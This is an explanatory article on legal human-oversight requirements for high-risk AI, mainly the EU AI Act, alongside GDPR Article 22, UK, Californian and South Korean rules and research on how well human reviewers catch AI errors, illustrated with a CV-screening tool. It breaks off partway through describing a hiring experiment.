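# Human oversight requirements for high-risk AI and why regulation tends to lag deployment

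## Which AI systems count as high-risk and what the law asks of them

Human oversight requirements are legal duties to design and run an AI system so that the people supervising it can understand, overrule and stop it. Lawmakers apply them mainly to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a visa, or that keep a dangerous product safe. The same laws usually require checks before such a system goes on sale and monitoring afterwards. These laws also tend to come late. Employers, banks and police forces already use high-risk systems, but many of the duties are not yet in force.

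The European Union has the fullest set of such duties, in the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. It prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. It allows high-risk systems only under strict conditions, imposes transparency duties on some other systems, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The conditions for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

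### Systems, providers and deployers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the current Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Plenty of ordinary software falls outside that definition, and so does some automated decision-making, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out.

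A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether free or paid. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, as an employer does with a hiring tool. An organisation can be both, as when a bank builds a credit-scoring model for its own use. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used in the EU.

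Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on the technique it uses, so the same model can be high-risk in one product and not in another. The intended purpose is the use that the provider has in mind and states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In the European Commission's view, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid the classification if the provider's marketing or examples promote those uses.

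### Two routes into the class

Article 6(1) sets out the first route to high-risk status, which is based on existing product law and has two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body before it can go on sale. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

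The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, narrowed this route because legislators thought the old definition of a safety component risked covering more systems than the dangers justified. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify unless a malfunction could hurt someone.

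The second route, in Article 6(2), covers stand-alone systems and depends on a list of uses in Annex III. The list has eight areas.

| Area | One of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding on admissions |
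| Employment | Recruiting and selecting staff |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials to examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judicial authorities |

Only the specific uses on the list count, so a system is not high-risk merely because it relates to one of the areas. For example, a tool that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that assesses a company from its balance sheets is not. The European Commission does not count an accounting firm's AI system under law enforcement when the firm uses it to meet a legal duty to detect money laundering, because the firm is acting on its own behalf and not for the police.

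A CV-screening tool is a typical case of the second route. Suppose an employer buys one from a vendor. The tool compares each application with the job description, scores the applicant and shows recruiters a ranked list. Recruiters can still open any file and overrule the ranking. The European Commission describes a nearly identical system in its draft and classifies it as high-risk, because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could, for instance, push candidates with disabilities down the list. Recruitment is among the listed uses because hiring is the main way into the labour market and employers have far more power and information than applicants.

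### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes the case where it does not materially influence a decision. The Act ties this to four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something that a person has already finished.
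- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system, and an authority can ask to see this record. Nobody carries out a separate inquiry into how risky the system is, which may be why the European Commission wants a narrow reading of all four conditions.

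Its hiring examples show roughly which tools are exempt. Software that schedules interviews is exempt, as is software that checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register or organises the contents of CVs in a database for recruiters to search. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is also exempt, but one that comes up with the qualifications itself is not. A system that scores, ranks or labels material as more or less useful does more than a narrow procedural task. Splitting a ranking tool into small modules that each look harmless would not exempt it, because the Commission would assess them together.

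A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for the exception. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The European Commission applies this rule to recruiters as well as applicants. Software that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's recruitment decisions could qualify for the exception, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

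In hiring, this seems to leave the exception rather small. Almost anything a vendor would want to sell as "screening" evaluates applicants using their personal data, and so profiles them. The CV tool in the example doesn't qualify for the exception, both because it does more than a minor task and because it profiles applicants.

### Adding a person does not change the class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if it only advises and a recruiter makes every decision. The Commission reasons that the class depends on what a system is for, which a person's involvement cannot change. The Act requires human oversight of systems that are already in the high-risk class. The degree of human involvement can help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring that a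 person take part.

In one example from the Commission's draft, software runs background checks and sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but in practice the output heavily influences who advances, and recruiters may drop the "high risk" applicants before anyone has read their files.

This reading fits the text of the Act well. Annex III lists uses without specifying how much a person contributes to each. Legislators did make human control relevant in Article 7. When the Commission decides whether to add a new use to the list, it must consider whether a person can override the system. The words "materially influencing" in Article 6(3) are more open to dispute, because a vendor could argue that recruiters at a particular firm mostly ignore the score. But the vendor has to classify its tool before selling it, when it cannot know how any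 customer's recruiters will use it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They still appear to be a draft, although the Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for them. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not include final guidelines in its list of the main developments up to 24 November.

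### The seven requirements

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that a high-risk system must meet.

- Article 9, risk management: the provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life and reduce them to an acceptable level.
- Article 10, data: the provider must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must examine them for bias.
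- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider must draw up a file before the system goes on sale that shows how it complies, and keep the file up to date.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime.
- Article 13, transparency: deployers must be able to interpret the output, with the help of instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the oversight measures.
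- Article 14, human oversight: the design must allow people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it consistently.

The AI Act regulates high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, through the same system that EU law uses for machinery and medical devices. The law states in general terms what a product must achieve. The manufacturer then shows that its product does so through a conformity assessment, which for some products involves an outside body. It signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Importers and distributors check for the marking, and national market surveillance authorities can act against products that fall short. Faulty products must be withdrawn or recalled.

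Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. In the product-safety model, the detail for general terms like this comes from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published the reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A provider can comply another way, but it must then document its method and defend it without that presumption.

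A vendor would therefore look to the standards to find out what it has to build, but most do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

Product law also fits hiring tools somewhat less well than it fits machines. It puts most of the burden on the manufacturer, before the sale. Article 9 follows this approach by limiting the provider's risk management to risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But much of what can go wrong with a ranked list of applicants depends on what recruiters do with it, and the Act relies on the deployer to manage those risks.

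### The vendor's duties and the employer's

In the CV-screening example, the vendor is the provider. It must ensure the tool meets all seven requirements and run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reporting. Before the first sale, it must complete the conformity assessment, sign the declaration, affix the CE marking and register the tool in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years. If the vendor later has reason to think the tool does not comply, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool and tell its customers.

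The employer is the deployer, and its duties are mostly in Article 26. It must use the tool according to the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so that they can use the means the vendor supplies to overrule a ranking. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities.

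Applicants have a right to know that the employer is using such a system on them. If the tool also ranks existing staff, for internal vacancies for instance, the employer must tell those employees and their representatives beforehand. A city council would have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but a private company that hires for itself normally would not. Article 27 places that duty on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organizations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

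Under Article 25, the employer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on the tool, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that bought the exempt kind of CV database and reconfigured it to score applicants would take on all the vendor's duties, including conformity assessment. The original vendor would have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

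## What human oversight means in law

Most of the AI Act's rules on human oversight are in Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 covers what the provider must build so that people can supervise a high-risk system, and Article 26 covers the people the deployer assigns to oversee it. Neither requires a person to make each decision. EU data protection law instead gives individuals rights against decisions that a machine makes alone, and the UK and California have followed that older approach. If an employer involves a recruiter in using a CV-screening tool, the tool can fall outside the rules on automated decisions, but the AI Act still applies.

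### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act does not define effective oversight, but under Article 14(2) oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements those requirements, so a vendor cannot train a CV-screening tool on skewed data and rely on recruiters to correct the results.

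Human oversight also aims to address misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee, including misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. A provider can predict that a recruiter with 400 applications will read the top 20 and skip the rest, whatever the manual recommends. The provider's oversight measures should probably account for this behaviour.

Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Before the sale, the provider must build some of them into the system, where technically feasible, and identify others for the deployer to carry out. The vendor of a CV tool might build a screen that shows which parts of a CV raised or lowered the score, and leave it to the employer to have someone read a sample of low-ranked applications every week. This gives vendors some room to pass work to their customers, since the vendor may only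 have to describe the deployer's measures in the instructions.

Article 14(4) is the most concrete part. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it
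- interpret the output correctly
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The item on automation bias requires only that a vendor enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. An on-screen warning might be enough, even if it changed nobody's behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can resist the bias. The item on overriding is stricter because it applies "in any particular situation". This wording suggests that a recruiter must be able to override the system's result for an individual applicant, and that being able to adjust the scoring for the next vacancy would not be enough.

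The stop button works better for machines than for hiring software. A robot arm is usually safe when it stands still. If an employer stops its CV tool the day before a deadline, recruiters may face hundreds of unsorted applications and may choose worse than the tool would have. A sensible provider would plan for this, for instance by having the system list applications in the order they arrived when the tool is stopped. The Act leaves such choices to the provider.

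### Two people for every biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people.

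The two-person check has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems, so much of the rule's practical effect depends on how many member states use the exception.

Police forces that are exempt from the two-person check still face a weaker limit. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's document, they may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match. Article 5 sets this limit for live identification, and Article 26 sets it for identification from recordings. A proper check of the match by one officer would presumably be enough to comply.

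### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not define these terms. For a CV tool, competence plausibly means knowing the job and what the score can and cannot show. Authority is easier to check. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's signature to shortlist a low-ranked applicant lacks it. Support ought to include time, but Article 26 sets no minimum time per file and no maximum caseload. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so an employer could give the task to every recruiter or to one specialist for ten offices.

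If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, injuries and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully discriminates against older applicants could qualify. Banks and other financial institutions meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

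Much of this depends on the vendor's manual, which guides how the employer uses and monitors the tool. If the manual has little detail, the employer's duties are narrower, but the duty to appoint competent people with real authority does not come from the manual.

### The softer duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act places a more general duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. The original text required organisations to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the July 2026 amendment, they need only take measures to support its development, and the new text adds that they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

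The European Union's legislators explained in the recitals to the amendment that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. They tasked the Commission and the member states with helping, for example through training opportunities and practical examples.

The amendment did not change Article 26(2), which requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training. An employer cannot answer a complaint about an untrained overseer by pointing to the weaker Article 4. But Article 4 has applied since February 2025, whereas Article 26 will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the only provision in the Act that requires an employer to do anything about training recruiters who use a CV tool.

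### Article 22 GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a job or a loan would normally count. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

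An employer could try to get around the word "solely" by having a recruiter click "confirm" under each automated rejection and arguing that a person took part. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this argument in 2018 guidelines, which require the involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole in the rule in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. It argued that its scoring was only preparation and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would be left unprotected, because the lender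 could say its employee made the decision and the agency could say the lender did.

The ruling matters for hiring, although its reach is unclear. If an employer relies heavily on a vendor's scores, the scoring could be the decision in the Court's sense, even with a recruiter at the end of the process. However, SCHUFA calculated its scores independently and sold them to many lenders, while an employer usually runs a CV tool on its own applicants for its own vacancy. A court might well focus on what the recruiter does instead.

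The Digital Omnibus on AI amended three regulations but not the GDPR, so it left Article 22 unchanged. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article in a separate bill. The new wording would keep "solely" but make clear that a firm may use the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR differ most in the effect of adding a person. Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a person is really involved in making it. A high-risk AI system remains high-risk even with a person overseeing it, and Article 14 requires that the person be able to oversee it effectively. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so an employer may have to satisfy both.

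### A gate or a switch

People often describe all of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the phrase obscures the difference between two roles, and they propose a causal test to separate them. If no decision can be made when the person does nothing, the person is a gate, or in the loop. If a decision is made anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is a switch, or on the loop.

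This differs from the more familiar sliding scale of automation. On one well-known scale from 2000, the computer acts at level 5 only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two levels, because if the person does not respond, the computer acts only at level 6.

A switch can take three forms, depending on when the person acts:

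- **Real-time:** the person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. A batch of decisions that waits overnight for review still belongs here.
- **Delayed:** the person looks at past decisions, for instance in a weekly audit, and corrects how the system will behave in future.
- **Advance:** the person sets limits on what the system may do before it runs, and can revise them in the light of experience.

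Only real-time oversight can change the outcome for the applicant whose file is being reviewed. Delayed and advance oversight address the decision-making process and may protect more people in the long run. Advance oversight may also be the only workable form for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

A mandatory sign-off is a gate, even when it has become routine, because the decision can't take effect without it. If a manager approves 300 rejections in a minute, every rejection depends on that approval, but the manager may not have assessed any of them.

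With a veto window, a tool might send rejections after 48 hours unless a recruiter objects, so they go out even when the recruiter is on holiday. A recruiter who watches and lets a rejection through has no causal effect on it, but Baum and Laux still see a point in watching because the recruiter would have stopped a faulty rejection.

Automatic emergency braking acts before the driver could react, so the driver can neither approve the braking beforehand nor stop it in real time. Someone who can adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance exercises advance oversight, but if nobody can revisit those settings once the car is in use, they are part of its design.

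Baum and Laux go further and claim that human oversight in the legal sense always means being a switch. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene, and whose position allows them to reduce its risks substantially. They treat a person who must act for the process to run as part of that process rather than its overseer. They conclude that a well-prepared switch under Article 14 can protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to call for.

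The point about protection is persuasive, but the strict definition does not fit the text of Article 14 very well. The two-person check for biometric matches is a gate, yet it appears in the article headed "Human oversight". The clause on automation bias mentions in particular systems that give recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which suggests legislators expected the decision-maker and the overseer to be the same person in many cases. Baum and Laux do not set out to interpret the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles.

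They see a danger in that combination, though. Someone who works through the ranked list all day has an incentive to finish it and may come to see applicants the way the tool does, which makes it harder to notice when the tool is wrong. They suggest adding a second layer of oversight by someone outside the daily work, or designing the system to show where the user's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

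### The United Kingdom: meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The EU's data protection authorities had already interpreted "solely" in roughly this way.

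The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully. A government could use this power to settle quickly whether CV screening meets the test.

The test became more explicit, but failing it now has milder consequences. The EU's version gives people a right not to face such decisions, with listed exceptions. The UK now generally allows them as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A human therefore often gets involved only after the decision, and only if the applicant asks.

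Tighter limits remain for solely automated decisions based even partly on special categories of data, such as health or trade union membership. These decisions require either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal basis. An employer could become subject to these limits unintentionally, because applicants mention disabilities and union posts in their CVs.

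The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An unused opportunity to intervene is therefore enough to keep an intelligence agency's decision from counting as entirely automated. It is probably not enough for an employer, because a recruiter who never opens a file can hardly have had a meaningful part in the decision on it.

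### California: three conditions for the reviewer

California's rules come from its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and they are the most precise about what the person must do. In the regulations of the CPPA (2026), a business uses "automated decisionmaking technology" if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

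- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This resembles a short version of Articles 14(4) and 26(2), but it has the opposite function. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the business is not using automated decision-making technology, so these duties do not apply. The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) had a broader definition that also included technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. It would probably have covered a CV tool even with an attentive recruiter.

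A business that does not meet the conditions must notify applicants before it uses the tool for a significant decision, such as hiring. It must explain how the tool works and what part, if any, a person plays. On request, it must explain how it used the output in the applicant's case. It must also let applicants opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who must consider what they submit and can overturn the decision.

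In hiring, an employer also need not offer the opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations here rely on the quality of the tool instead of a human check, so an employer could let software reject applicants without anyone looking at their files, provided the employer gave notice and explained itself when asked.

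Businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Government bodies and many non-profits are not covered, so a California city council could use the same CV tool without meeting these duties.

### South Korea: supervision without a threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's model. Most of its duties apply to "high-impact" AI. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act defines this as AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the areas it lists. One area is evaluations with a significant impact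 on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments", so a CV tool is an obvious candidate.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) places most of the high-impact duties in Articles 31 and 33 to 36. Article 34 requires human management and supervision of the system, along with risk management, explanation, user protection and documentation. As in the AI Act, the duty depends on the type of system, so it still applies when a person made the decision. But the Korean article has no counterpart to the five abilities in the AI Act's Article 14(4), and it leaves the details to the science ministry.

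South Korea has started enforcing its AI Framework Act lightly. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that the government would impose no fines for at least a year and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

### The CV-screening tool under each test

The table applies the tests to four different ways an employer can run the same CV tool. The answers are inferences from the wording of the rules, not rulings by a court or regulator.

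| How the employer uses the tool | Recruiter's role | Solely automated under Article 22 GDPR? | Meaningful involvement in the UK? | Human involvement in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads each file with its score, then decides | Gate | Probably not, unless the score largely settles the outcome | Probably | Yes, if the recruiter understands the score and can depart from it |
| A recruiter approves the tool's shortlist without opening any files | Gate | Probably | Probably not | No |
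| The tool rejects low scorers after 48 hours unless a recruiter objects | Real-time switch | Probably, for files that nobody opened | Probably not, for the same files | No, for the same files |
| The tool rejects low scorers at once, and the personnel department reviews the figures every month | Delayed switch | Yes | No | No |

The causal test and the legal tests give different results in the second row. The recruiter is a gate, just like the one who reads every file, but does nothing that would legally count as involvement. The legal question depends more on what the person knows, reads and has the power to change than on their causal position.

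Under the AI Act, the tool is high-risk in all four rows, and the employer needs competent overseers in each. The monthly review looks weakest. It could reveal that the tool marks down people with career breaks, but by then the applicants rejected last month may have lost their chance. Article 14(4) calls for overseers to be able to override or reverse the output in any particular situation. A veto window would meet that requirement better if recruiters had time to use it.

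Even the recruiter who reads every file cannot provide all the oversight Article 14 is meant to secure. Someone who handles one vacancy sees perhaps a hundred scores and cannot tell that the tool treats career breaks the same way in every other department. Spotting that pattern and acting on it takes someone with access to the whole firm's figures and the authority to suspend the tool. An employer would probably need both people to meet the aim of Article 14 and not merely its wording.

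## Whether human overseers catch the errors of AI systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, but it sets no test of whether they do. An employer could appoint trained recruiters, let them overrule its CV-screening tool, and still not know whether they stop any of its mistakes. Researchers have studied people who supervise machines for decades, first in cockpits and control rooms and more recently in hospitals, courts and personnel departments. They have found that overseers often miss errors, and that they also overrule correct outputs.

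### Two override rates and a break-even point

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. A person can take over when the system fails, spot and override individual errors, or rely on the system selectively enough that the two together do better than either alone.

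Oversight laws mostly rely on people to spot errors, and two rates measure how well they do it. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that overseers override. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they override. Both are needed to judge overseers, because someone who rejected every output would have a perfect catch rate.

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 yes-or-no screening decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers reverse 40% of the wrong decisions, which leaves 300 errors. They also reverse 3% of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 285 errors. The review has therefore increased the total from 500 errors to 585. Yet these reviewers look fairly careful, since they left 97% of the right decisions alone and were about 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

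To find the break-even point, let W be the number of wrong outputs, R the number of right ones, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. Review removes c × W errors and adds f × R. It reduces the total only if c × W is larger than f × R, which is the same as:

c / f > R / W

In the example, R / W is 9,500 / 500, or 19, but the reviewers' catch rate divided by their false override rate is only 40 / 3, or about 13. To break even, they would have to catch 57% of the errors or cut their false overrides to 2.1%.

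The threshold is harder to meet when the tool is more accurate. If the tool were right 99% of the time, the threshold would be 99, and the same reviewers would increase errors from 100 to 357. If it were right only 80% of the time, the threshold would be 4, and they would reduce errors from 2,000 to 1,440.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. If reviewers look only at rejections, and wrongly rejecting a good applicant does five times as much harm as interviewing a poor one, the threshold falls to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The rule also assumes that reversing a wrong answer produces the right one. That is true of yes-or-no decisions, but a recruiter who departs from a ranked list can replace one poor choice with another. For such tasks, an override should count as a catch only if the final decision is right.

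### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias lowers the catch rate. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition of the bias that covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, raises the false override rate because people disregard a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

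Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where surgery or a panel of experts can often establish the right answer. In one randomised crossover trial, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament. They read each scan twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen. They were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% of the time with the AI. But in 132 readings, the AI gave a wrong diagnosis and a clinician who was right alone was wrong with the AI's help. These readings made up 45.5% of the clinicians' mistakes with the AI.

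Despite that percentage, the trial's figures suggest that the clinicians were effective overseers. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians still got about 67% of those right. When the AI was right, they went wrong in only about 0.7% of the readings. The first rate is about 100 times the second, and it needed to be only about 10 times as high for their corrections to outnumber the errors they introduced, because the AI was right about 10 times as often as it was wrong. The AI did impair their judgement somewhat, since they got 77% of the same difficult readings right when working alone. Clinicians without training in sports medicine gained the most from the AI but were also the most easily misled by it.

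Other doctors have done much worse at catching AI errors. The Radiological Society of North America reported a study in which radiologists and other physicians received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. Local explanations pointed to the part of the image behind the advice, while global ones showed similar earlier cases. When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively.

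The break-even rule also implies that review helps only while the tool's accuracy is below c / (c + f) and does harm above that threshold. The table gives this threshold for the worked example and both medical studies.

| Overseers | Catch rate | False override rate | Tool accuracy above which review adds errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in the worked example | 40% | 3% | 93% |
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 67% | 0.7% | 99% |
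| Physicians in RSNA's report, local explanations | 23.6% | 7.2% | 77% |
| Physicians in RSNA's report, global explanations | 26.1% | 14.7% | 64% |

The physicians in RSNA's report would have added errors to any tool that was right more than about three quarters of the time, whereas the knee clinicians would have improved almost any tool. One plausible reason is that the knee task was narrow and the researchers had told the clinicians how reliable the AI was at each confidence level.

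*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a more recent crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 cases the pathologist became less accurate by adopting its error. That is a good result, but the threshold here is about 43, the ratio of the AI's right answers to its wrong ones. Pathologists who wrongly overrode even 2% of its right answers would need to catch 86% of its errors to break even.

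Trials of chatbots suggest that doctors also ignore a good deal of sound advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark study of second opinions from language models, reviews several of these trials. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) concludes that relying too little on AI does more harm than relying on it too much.

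The pattern seems to hold beyond medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were, while the combination brought gains where it was not. The break-even rule predicts roughly this, because a more accurate tool leaves people fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change.

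Overseers are poor judges of their own performance. After the knee trial, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found something similar among 36 people who supervised AI agents that write software. Participants were about equally confident in every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. Many ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault. An employer will therefore learn very little by asking its recruiters whether they can tell when the CV tool is wrong.

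### Two experiments on hiring

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of people who would oversee hiring and lending tools under the AI Act. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first created a pool of applicants whose performance they knew. More than 500 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that showed how much borrowed money they would repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well, including a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and a "fair" AI whose inputs, unlike those of the generic one, excluded gender and nationality.

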